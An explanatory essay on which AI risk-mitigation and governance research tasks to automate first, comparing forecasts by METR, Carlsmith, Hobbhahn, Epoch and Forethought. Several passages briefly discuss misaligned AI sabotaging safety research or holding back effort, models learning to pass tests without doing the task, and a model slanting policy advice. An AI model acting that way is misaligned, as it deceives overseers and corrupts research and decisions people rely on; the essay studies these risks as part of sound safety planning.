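# Which AI risk-mitigation tasks to automate first

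## What AI risk mitigation involves and what automating it means

AI risk mitigation is work to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known part is technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the rest resembles the ordinary work of a ministry, an insurer or a think tank. It includes finding out what AI systems are doing in the world, estimating how likely a given harm is, writing rules, checking that companies follow them, and getting governments to agree. Governance research, the study of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, covers a good share of this work. Regulators, auditors and company risk teams do most of the remainder.

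Language models (AI systems that are trained on text and write in ordinary language) can now do parts of that work. So can agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search or code. How soon they can take over a task is a separate question from whether it is worth handing over first, because a task can be very easy to automate but hardly worth the effort.

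### The kinds of work

International risk-management standards describe part of what AI risk mitigation involves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows those standards in dividing risk management into five stages. An organisation first plans, which includes deciding how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how severe and how likely each harm is, evaluates the results against its initial criteria, and mitigates until the risk is acceptable. Reporting, monitoring and consultation run alongside these stages.

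That scheme suits a company with a model to release. It is less suited to a government that must decide whether to regulate the company, or to a researcher who advises the government. The table sorts the work more broadly. Its sample questions adapt ones that Barnard and Robertson proposed to newcomers in *AI governance and strategy*, soon after President Biden's executive order on AI.

| Kind of work | What people do | A sample question |
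|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Find, read and organise documents and data | Who supplies what in the production of AI chips? |
| Forecasting | Put dates and probabilities on future events | How long would Chinese developers need to catch up with a US breakthrough? |
| Estimating risk | Judge how likely and how bad a harm is | How likely is deliberate misuse of AI to cause a global catastrophe? |
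| Drafting and comparing policies | Write rules and weigh the alternatives | Should the UK create an AI regulator, and with what structure? |
| Checking compliance | Compare conduct with a rule | How can inspectors stop firms from gaming safety tests, as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests? |
| Consulting the public | Collect views and take account of them | When can civil society groups influence EU standards? |
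| Negotiating | Trade concessions between parties | Could China use its raw materials to bargain for looser US chip controls? |
| Setting strategy | Choose which problems and approaches come first | Should the prospect of a Chinese lead make the US less willing to slow down? |

### One project, from question to recommendation

Take a question that Barnard and Robertson thought neglected: do voluntary standards make an industry safer? They expected the United States to regulate AI largely through standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, and they knew of no statistical estimate of how far such standards reduce accidents. Earlier research had compared case studies from other industries and stopped there. Suppose a think-tank researcher takes up the question and means to finish by telling a legislature whether to leave an AI standard voluntary or make it binding. The project might go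 like this:

1. Narrow the question: which standards, which industries, and what counts as an accident.
2. Find the earlier studies and read them.
3. Collect accident records from the years before and after each standard came in.
4. Extract the dates and counts from those records into one table.
5. Choose a comparison that can separate the effect of the standard from everything else that changed.
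6. Write the code, run the estimate, and vary the assumptions.
7. Decide whether a result from, say, aviation carries over to AI.
8. Weigh the options and draft the recommendation.
9. Send the draft to officials, firms and critics, and revise it.
10. Publish, and persuade legislators to read it.

All ten fall under the job title "policy researcher." AI can't do that job, at least not yet, but knowing this is of little use in deciding which steps to automate. A language model can do the extraction step by filling in the table, and a colleague can check fifty rows against the original reports in an afternoon. Choosing the comparison is much harder, because industries often adopt a standard after a run of bad accidents, when accidents might have fallen anyway. Barnard and Robertson warn that natural experiments and good data are both scarce here. A mistake in choosing the comparison makes the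 recommendation unreliable even if the table is accurate.

Figures from inside an AI company show the same unevenness. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of its own research, OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A single success rate for "AI research" would hide this threefold difference between closely related tasks.

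Splitting a job into tasks can lose information, though. A researcher who fills in the accident table by hand may notice that an agency changed its definition of "accident" halfway through the series, and will remember this when choosing the comparison. If a model fills in the table, the person choosing the comparison may never learn of the change. So tasks are the right unit for deciding what to automate, provided somebody also makes sure that such information is passed from one task to the next.

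Human teams already divide the work this way. A paper by Ziosi and colleagues, with 29 contributors, reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems by type: missing scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, or poor implementation of what is already agreed. It names the parties best placed to act but deliberately proposes no solutions, because people closer to each situation might formulate them better. In the example above, this would mean stopping before the recommendation.

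### Pipeline automation and research automation

Marius Hobbhahn distinguishes two meanings of "automating research" in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out, with some adaptation to circumstances. For example, AI might extract accident counts according to written instructions. In research automation, AI takes over increasingly large parts of the research, including the choice of ideas to test, as when an agent is asked to find a better way of telling whether standards work.

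Hobbhahn expects both pipelines and research automation to develop gradually. A pipeline starts with simple protocols based on human expertise. As its builders make the protocols more sophisticated and add specialist knowledge, agents take over large parts of the implementation. Eventually they also do most of the narrow conceptual work, while people steer and verify. Research automation starts with chores such as extending a list of examples. It then moves to well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, then four hours, and then to loosely scoped projects of eight hours or more. It ends with months-long projects in which the AI makes almost all the decisions and has ideas as good as a leading researcher's.

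When he wrote, Hobbhahn thought that existing AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research. That scepticism is now somewhat dated. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, which would place them near the middle of his scale for that one field. At that rate, someone must still identify the 54% of attempts that fail.

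His examples are technical, such as generating tests of model behaviour or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The distinction is harder to apply to governance. He expects pipeline automation to advance faster in some fields than in others because some have much better protocols. Ziosi and colleagues report that most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and that stable scientific consensus is lacking. Where experts do not agree on the steps, there is no pipeline to automate yet, and a model that produces a confident risk assessment anyway has in effect made up the procedure.

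### How much to hand over

How involved a person stays is a separate choice. With assistance, a person does the task and uses AI for parts of it, such as explaining a clause in a statute. With automation under human checking, the AI does the whole task and a person examines the output before anyone relies on it. With full delegation, the output takes effect without anyone checking it first. Any of these can apply to a pipeline or to research. An agency could fully delegate sorting incoming letters by topic, which is a simple pipeline, and allow AI only to assist in deciding what the letters mean for policy.

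In practice, human checking ranges from reading every line to glancing at a summary. The longer checking takes, the less time automation saves, and if checking an answer takes as long as producing it, the only possible gain is a second opinion.

Three terms help in deciding which tasks to hand over to AI. Amenability is how readily present or near-future AI can do a task; one scoring model breaks it into seven factors. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right. Priority is how much the world gains from automating a task earlier than it would otherwise be automated. Transcribing meetings, for example, is useful and highly amenable but low priority, because software firms will automate it without encouragement, so a funder concerned with AI risk gains little by paying for it.

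Verifiability matters most when deciding whether to check an AI's work or delegate to it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He suggests doing a great deal of this research first and using the results to help automate the rest safely. Governance work gets less of this feedback. People can check a forecast when its date arrives, but they may have to wait a decade to test a recommendation on liability law, and even then they can't observe what would have happened under the other law. A language model can write a fluent strategy memo in a minute, so the task is amenable to automation in a shallow sense, but the memo's quality is almost impossible to verify.

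Hobbhahn raises a related objection to building a very capable AI and asking it to "solve alignment". The developers would need grounds to trust the system, the request is underspecified, and people might be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. The same problems apply to asking an AI to "write our AI policy".

### Why the order matters

Protective work can come after the capability it is meant to manage. A test for dangerous behaviour is much less useful once the model is deployed, and a reporting rule can't help with an accident that happened before it took effect. Hobbhahn proposes using each generation of AI to make the next one safer, which requires having the procedures ready when a new model appears. He adds that safety measures depend on one another. For example, developers need tests that justify trusting a model before they can rely on it to monitor an untrusted one.

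AI capabilities, meanwhile, seem to be improving faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on Anthropic's own index, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, models would improve as much in the two years it might take to write a rule as they would have in nearly four years before.

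Some protective work will not speed up to match. Hobbhahn lists physical security, organisational habits and company politics among the things that take months or years however much cognitive labour is available. Public hearings and treaty ratification plausibly belong on the same list. This is a reason to start early on the work these processes depend on. A forum post, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, quotes a rough calculation by Ryan Greenblatt for safety and security work. It assumes one year with AI that multiplies output by three and another with AI that multiplies it by ten, then halves the benefit to account for integration delays and other friction, which leaves about six extra years of effective work. Greenblatt calls this estimate optimistic.

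However, the same post suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until agents can carry out a detailed plan, since months of human effort now might replace very little machine effort later. Hobbhahn expects later systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but thinks a head start of a few months or years is still worth having. The research organisation Forethought has based a proposal on this concern with timing.

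### What agents can now do

METR's main measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human completion time $t$. One way to write such a curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Both describe the difficulty of a task in human hours, and neither is the length of time an agent can run unattended.

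By this measure, the best agents can complete, about half the time, self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person around two working days, and perhaps longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because the agents had reached the top end of its tasks. At 80% reliability, Naam reads the chart as showing about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It found some capabilities still growing exponentially, with weaker results on tasks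 that call for judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time-horizon estimates are less reliable than they look. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertain task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

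Naam's objection goes further. Using data from inside two companies, he puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap between his figures and METR's arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, more like a contractor on the first day than an employee who knows the code. Naam cites an estimate that this alone could account for a factor of up to ten, but his gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold.

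A more basic problem for policy work is that METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones with clear criteria that a computer can score. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. When fields differ that much, we can't infer a policy horizon from a software horizon. The METR tasks closest to policy work are probably the judgment-heavy ones in the November update, where models did poorly, but designing an evaluation is still quite different from advising a legislature.

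A comparable measurement for policy would need human completion times, which are easy to collect, and a way to score the answers. A second person could score the accident table or the statistical code in the standards project. To score the recommendation, experts would have to agree on what a good one looks like. They would also be scoring the work as a whole, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when scored this way, even in software.

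## Predicting which research areas will be automated first

Without a time horizon for policy work, predictions of what AI will take over first have to be based on features of the work itself. The most explicit attempt, which covers only technical research, is *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, posted around January 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It scores ten research areas on seven factors and combines the scores into one number per area.

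The author predicts the order in which research areas will "arrive" but gives no dates. An area arrives when AI speeds it up tenfold, so that one year produces as much progress as ten years would at today's pace. This doesn't require full automation. The tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and the author expects roughly the same conclusions for any speed-up between 2 and 30 times.

### The seven factors

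Five of the areas count as safety research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people struggle to check), AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. The other five make AI more capable: algorithms for initial training, methods for refining a model afterwards, generating training data, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and making models cheaper to train and run.

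The last two columns below are simple averages of the author's scores, which run from 1 to 10. A higher score always means that the area is easier to speed up.

| Factor | Weight | An area scores high if | Safety mean | Capabilities mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | its smallest useful tasks are short | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Insight against engineering | 1.5 | it needs routine or engineering work more than new ideas | 4.94 | 7.09 |
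| Data availability | 0.2 | many papers and open codebases exist to train on | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | clear, accessible criteria separate success from failure | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Compute against labour | 2.5 | a shortage of labour holds it back more than a shortage of computing power | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Scheming risk | 0.4 | a misaligned AI is unlikely to sabotage the work or hold back effort | 1.20 | 8.60 |
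| Economic incentive | 0.5 | AI companies want to automate it | 3.95 | 9.13 |

The factors come from earlier writing by Carlsmith and Hobbhahn and from a set of interviews. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they spend their time and what they expected AI to take over. They disagreed widely about pace, but all eight thought that engineering would drive automation over the next five years. Coming up with hypotheses was vital but took comparatively little of their time, while coding and debugging took a great deal. This is decent evidence for the insight factor in machine learning, but it is little evidence about fields where researchers divide their time differently.

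To produce the 70 scores, the author skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on the day-to-day work in each area, then gave marks. Counts of papers on Google Scholar informed the data scores. For the insight factor, the author had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate ten papers from each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also marked every area on every factor. The author averaged the two sets, giving the human marks five-thirds the weight of the models'.

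Language models supply three-eighths of every score directly and influenced the other five-eighths through the reports and the paper ratings, so their marks are less independent of the author's than they appear. The models may also have been trained on the same essays the author read, in which case agreement between the two sets of marks would mostly reflect those shared sources.

### Recomputing the scores

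Each final score is a weighted average. If an area scores $s_i$ on factor $i$, and that factor has weight $w_i$, its amenability is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights add up to 8.6. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, taking the factors in the order of the table, this gives

$$A = \frac{7.62 + 1.5(7.56) + 0.2(4.12) + 2.5(3.62) + 2.5(7.62) + 0.4(1.00) + 0.5(5.38)}{8.6} = \frac{50.97}{8.6} \approx 5.93$$

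which is the highest score of any safety area. Safety areas average 5.21 and capabilities areas 6.45, and on this basis the author forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The exception is work on initial training algorithms, where computing power is the main constraint.

The next table repeats the calculation twice, leaving out one of the two heaviest factors each time and dividing by the remaining weight of 6.1.

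| Area | All factors | Without compute against labour | Without feedback quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.57 | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 | 5.13 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.94 | 5.12 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.82 | 6.35 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | 5.23 | 6.87 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.03** | **5.94** |
| Initial training algorithms | 5.37 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
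| Refinement after training | 6.21 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.18 | 6.31 |
| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.65 | 7.29 |
| Training and running efficiency | 7.09 | 7.84 | 6.25 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.27** | **6.02** |

Without the compute factor, the score for evaluations falls from 5.93 to 5.23, while the score for alignment theory falls from 4.04 to 1.60. Almost three-quarters of alignment theory's original score came from needing hardly any computing power. An area with equally low compute needs would score 3.6 even with the minimum of 1 on every other factor, so 4.04 is close to the lowest score such an area could get.

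This exposes a problem with adding the factors up. Most of them concern whether AI can do the work at all, while the compute factor concerns how much the field would gain from extra labour. A weighted average lets a high compute score make up for a low score on AI's ability to do the work, but plentiful chips won't speed up alignment theory if AI can't do it. It would make more sense to multiply the two scores, or to treat scarce computing power as a limit on the speed-up.

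The factor does measure something real, so deleting it altogether isn't the answer. Anthropic gave about 6% of the computing power in its AI research to safety work in one sample week in July, and it cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training frontier models, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports. (The low share could also mean that safety researchers at Anthropic would like more chips than they get.)

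Leaving out feedback quality, by contrast, shrinks the capabilities lead from 1.24 points to 0.08, which is too small to matter given how the author arrived at the scores. The forecast that capabilities research will speed up first therefore depends very heavily on the judgment that people find it much easier to tell good research from bad in capabilities than in safety. The author also says that safety lags furthest behind on feedback quality.

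### How far to trust the ranking

The author spent about a week on the model in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly, because the weights and scores are very uncertain. The model leaves out how easily people can run work in parallel, the effects of partial automation, researchers moving between fields, human bottlenecks, and problems getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A commenter argued that all five capabilities areas belong to the current way of building language models, and that inventing the transformer, the design behind those models, took a kind of creativity that none of the five captures. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if progress came from a different approach.

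The ranking depends heavily on who does the scoring. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a rougher forum post from 2026, scores fields on only two factors, feedback quality and economic incentive, each out of five. It ranks scalable oversight first and evaluations sixth of ten, whereas the seven-factor model ranks evaluations first among the safety areas and scalable oversight fourth of five. The rankings differ partly because the post predicts something different, namely when AI will run a whole research pipeline with few or no people. But they also reflect a disagreement about the facts, since the post gives interpretability full marks for feedback and the seven-factor model gives it 3.88 out of 10. Both rate theoretical work worst for feedback.

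There may not be much of an order to predict. The seven-factor author concedes that an advance in AI could speed up every area almost at once. A commenter on the second post expects this to happen, arguing that models lack a general ability to do exploratory research and will use it everywhere once they have it. Evidence from the wider economy weakly supports this view. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations by workers of AI's performance on text-based tasks from their own jobs. They found little sign of abilities surging in small sets of tasks, and a broad, continuous rise looks more likely. Even so, a steady rise would automate some tasks years before others if AI starts out much better at them, and its abilities in alignment theory and agent scaffolding look very far apart.

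### Carlsmith's ordering by feedback

If feedback does most of the work, it deserves a closer look than a mark out of ten. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by the way people evaluate it:

- "Number go up" work has a crisp metric, such as how accurately a model predicts the next piece of internet text.
- In what he calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or what a hypothesis predicts. Further experiments can settle many of them. He includes mathematics here because people are good at checking proofs.
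- Conceptual research offers no experiment or proof to appeal to, so people think about it, argue and come to a view. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

He expects evaluation to get harder further down the list. Good feedback helps automation because developers can train a model directly on it or use it to try things and keep what works. With poor feedback, a model may learn to satisfy the test without doing the task, or people may have no idea what to make of its output.

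Progress can be quick where the right answer is known in advance. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Judging whether the paper was worth writing is a conceptual task, and there is no similar record of progress on it.

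Carlsmith leaves open whether AI will be worst at conceptual work. Such work doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish, and he finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. METR's finding that models score philosophical arguments worse than people do is a reason for doubt, though scoring arguments and making them are different skills. Carlsmith's categories also overlap more than the list suggests. Experimenters doing normal science do conceptual work when they decide whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to, and a model trained only on results may never learn to do this.

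Feedback in capabilities research could also get worse. To find out whether a new model is better at week-long tasks, a developer has to either let it attempt some, which takes a week, or rely on a quicker proxy. If good proxies are hard to find, capabilities research will lose some of the advantage it gets from feedback.

### Epoch's task list

The seven-factor model scores whole fields, though its author thinks scoring individual tasks would be better. After one pilot interview, the author also concluded that asking researchers about a specific period, such as the last month, works better than having them rate things like data availability from 1 to 10, which is a fair criticism of the model's method.

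Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, breaks the work of AI companies into individual tasks. O\*NET is a database that economists use to study automation, and it divides about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help much here, since nearly everything an AI engineer does involves solving problems with hardware and software. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead lists over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, splits into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping models available to users. Monitoring runs then splits into individual tasks.

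The paper sensibly splits a task only if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It then estimates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it does most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

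These ratings are also subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but someone who does the job can dispute "AI does large chunks of this under close direction" much more easily than "3.88". They also describe the present, so repeating them shows change over time. Anthropic has already adopted the scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to estimate that Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Nothing it measured had reached level 5.

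Outsiders can't yet check that figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A task list also has limits, because AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and some tasks may disappear. For example, Epoch suggests that AI agents might not need memos summarising key findings if they can share results in some other way.

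### What carries over to governance

Governance research has no equivalent of Epoch's list. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* comes closest to a forecast, and it ranks technical governance seventh of the ten fields. The category is broad, ranging from verifying what computer chips are doing to forecasting. It scores three out of five for feedback because tracking hardware has clear criteria for success, while persuading regulators to adopt something does not.

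Some of the seven factors apply to governance work almost unchanged. Short tasks and routine tasks should still come first. Feedback quality probably matters even more than in technical research, because a single project can fall into more than one of Carlsmith's categories. In the standards project, the recommendation to the legislature is conceptual, while estimating how much standards reduce accidents is a weak kind of normal science. Carlsmith notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist.

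Feedback can vary even within one request. A researcher who uses a model to find gaps in a list of rail standards can look up an overlooked 1990s standard that appears in the output, but has no equally easy way to check an output stating that the list is complete.

A count of documents would overstate data availability in governance. Governments publish enormous quantities of laws, consultations and reports, but they seldom explain why ministers dropped an option or reveal what a negotiator would have settled for. Carlsmith worries that alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts to judge new ones, and this concern applies at least as strongly to AI policy.

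The risk of scheming also applies to advice about rules for AI, and in a broader form, because a model could slant that advice without a plan as elaborate as sabotaging research.

Two factors don't transfer well to governance work. Almost all governance tasks need very little computing power, so they would score near 10 on compute against labour and gain about 2.9 points whatever they involve. That would raise governance scores overall without helping to rank the tasks within it. The incentive factor measures what AI companies want, but much of the demand for governance work comes from ministries, law firms and compliance departments. AI companies may even prefer some of this work to stay slow, because it would help others regulate them. A weak incentive can also raise a task's priority, since outside funding then makes more difference.

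The most serious gap is one that the seven-factor author admits to, human bottlenecks. In governance these include getting meetings, getting access to confidential records, and earning the trust of the people who must act on the work. If AI makes a share $a$ of a project's duration $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Suppose the standards project takes 40 weeks, and 16 of them are spent waiting for a regulator to release accident records, arranging meetings with officials and answering their doubts. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project still takes 18.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project takes 16 weeks. The tenfold speed-up in the seven-factor model would require cutting those 16 weeks to four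 or less.

Something similar has happened in software, where the human part is much smaller. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. Governance could fare worse, because faster drafting lengthens the queue of drafts waiting for the same few officials. An eighth factor could measure the share of a project's calendar time spent waiting on other people. It would be easy to score from project records, and for governance work it should probably weigh about as much as feedback quality.

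## Choosing which applications to speed up

Predicting which tasks AI will take over first doesn't settle which ones should have priority. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, is the fullest proposal for setting those priorities. It addresses existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, so it also covers pandemics and computer security.

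Differential AI development means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-increasing ones. People can pursue it by slowing dangerous uses, speeding up protective ones, or favouring safer ways of building AI, such as assembling agents from language models whose steps people can read. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on speeding up protective applications and explain why in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Few people object to a better fact-checker, whereas trying to slow a technology sets you against everyone who wants it. One team can also build a useful tool without anybody's agreement, but a delay fails as soon as one developer goes ahead.

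### Three groups of applications, four ways to help

The proposal sorts promising applications by the step they help with.

| Group | What it helps people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | See problems coming and work out a response | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions |
| Coordination | Agree on a response and trust each other to keep to it | Negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
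| Risk-targeted | Carry out the response | Automated safety research, information security, detection of new pathogens |

The third group includes whatever the people working on a particular risk happen to need, which is why Vaintrob called it "sort of a cop-out cluster" on Forethought's podcast.

Suppose a foundation wants governments to have a good tool for negotiating AI agreements, and wants it sooner than it would otherwise appear. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four places where it could push:

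- **Data and evaluation.** The foundation could collect records of past negotiations, including the drafts that parties rejected, and write a benchmark that scores the resulting deals. Developers can train a model directly on a good benchmark, and they also tend to compete on it. Ideally it would improve negotiation without improving much else.
- **Scaffolding.** It could build software around an existing model, or train the model further on the task. Vaintrob recalls a 2023 paper from Epoch AI that found such improvements could match a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for initial training.
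- **Compute.** It could persuade AI companies or governments to reserve computing power for the tool. This should matter more as AI does more of the research, because changing research priorities may then be as easy as moving chips from one project to another.
- **Barriers to adoption.** Diplomats may be unable to use a tool that already works, because it doesn't meet their confidentiality rules. The foundation could pay for a version that does.

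The list omits new learning algorithms because they are usually too general to favour one application. The best push depends on what is limiting the tool, which in governance will often be adoption. Vaintrob thinks the underlying capability often exists months before anyone has a usable product, and she worries repeatedly about whether people will use these tools. A better benchmark would not shorten the 16 weeks that the standards project spent waiting for records and meetings.

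### Three tests for a task

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that people already working on an important problem automate tasks that are worth scaling up, self-contained and within reach. A task is worth scaling up if it recurs, which makes building a system worth the effort, and self-contained if it has clear inputs and outputs.

Extracting accident records in the standards project passes all three tests. The same operation is repeated for thousands of reports, the input is a report and the output is a row of the table, and current models can do it. Choosing the comparison fails the second test, because a good choice depends on scattered knowledge of how each industry came to adopt its standard. A think tank's reply to one consultation probably fails the first test, even if a model could write it well.

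People can also change the work until it passes. The proposal recommends standard templates, clear documentation and a collection of good examples. If the think tank recorded why it rejected each possible comparison, a later model could learn from those reasons.

These tests help a team plan its week, but they mostly measure how well a task suits automation. To decide which tasks to automate first, we have to ask how much sooner the tool would be ready and what would happen in the meantime.

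### What a four-month gain is worth

Companies that manufacture DNA to order screen each order for dangerous sequences. Suppose that in March a new AI model can redesign such sequences so that current screening software misses them. Without extra funding, developers would have better screening software ready in May, leaving two months without an adequate defence. If a funder paid for test data in advance, the software would be ready in January, two months before the new capability appeared.

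Let $g$ be the number of months by which the tool would have trailed the threat, and $s$ the number of months gained. The time without protection falls by

$$\min(s, \max(g, 0))$$

which is two months here, because two of the four months gained fall before there is anything to defend against. If the tool would have been ready before the threat anyway, the gain is zero.

Nobody knows $g$ in advance. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the threat to a year after it. A four-month speed-up then has a one-in-six chance of making the tool arrive before the threat instead of after it, and it reduces exposure by about 1.7 months on average.

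Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt stress cases where a small boost reverses the order in which a threat and its defence arrive. But speeding up a defence that still arrives after the threat can be worth more. They note that people also need time to build on a new capability. If DNA companies take three months to install the software, protection starts in August by default and in April with funding. Both dates fall after the threat arrives, but the speed-up now removes four months of exposure instead of two. Reversing the order matters most when a single early attack could do irreparable harm.

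When AI progresses faster, a month's lead represents a larger difference in capability, so falling a month behind is worse. But the next general model also arrives sooner, and it may do everything the specialised tool did. Like Hobbhahn, Vaintrob accepts that much early work will become obsolete but thinks a temporary lead is still worth having. She adds that an early forecasting tool, for example, could produce data that helps build its successor. Model-specific scaffolding therefore seems worth building only for use in the next few months, while datasets should stay useful for longer.

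### An easy task and a neglected one

In another hypothetical case, a funder can afford to speed up only one of two tasks. The first is writing weekly summaries of new AI bills for companies' lawyers. The second is tracking, from ministry documents in a dozen languages, whether governments have kept the promises they made at international AI summits. Current models can do the first easily, but the second only with a good deal of extra work.

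| | Bill summaries | Summit promises |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the funding works | 95% | 50% |
| Months gained if it works | 1 | 18 |
| Benefit per month, in arbitrary units | 10 | 3 |
| **Expected benefit** | **9.5** | **27** |

The summaries are easier to automate and more useful in any given month, but law firms will pay for them, so the funder would get them only a month sooner. Tracking promises has no obvious customer, and the governments best placed to pay for it might not want anyone to fund it. Tracking promises is therefore almost three times as good a use of the money, even though it is harder to automate. The seven-factor model of technical research counts commercial incentive in a field's favour, which is appropriate for predicting which fields will be automated first but not for deciding which to fund.

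Many tasks have no customer because they aren't worth doing, so neglect alone isn't enough reason to speed one up. If a month of tracking promises were worth one unit instead of three, the expected benefit would be 9, slightly less than that of the summaries.

### Brundage's argument from running costs

Another reason to expect AI to help with governance is that people can run so much of it. Training an AI system costs much more than running it once. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance* that by the time a developer finishes the first model of a new generation, an enormous number of copies of older models can be available to inspect it. Brundage adds that people can also use more computing power on a single question, by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling its answer thousands or millions of times.

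As a hypothetical example, say a new model costs $500 million to train and an older model can review a transcript of the new model's behaviour for $1. Then 1% of the training budget would pay to review five million transcripts, more than any team of human inspectors could read.

Brundage says the argument works only if a sizeable share of the world's computing power goes to protective work, and he would like more research on how to ensure this. Companies have obvious alternative uses for their chips. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in its sample week covers only one company's research, but it suggests that protective work won't get a large share automatically.

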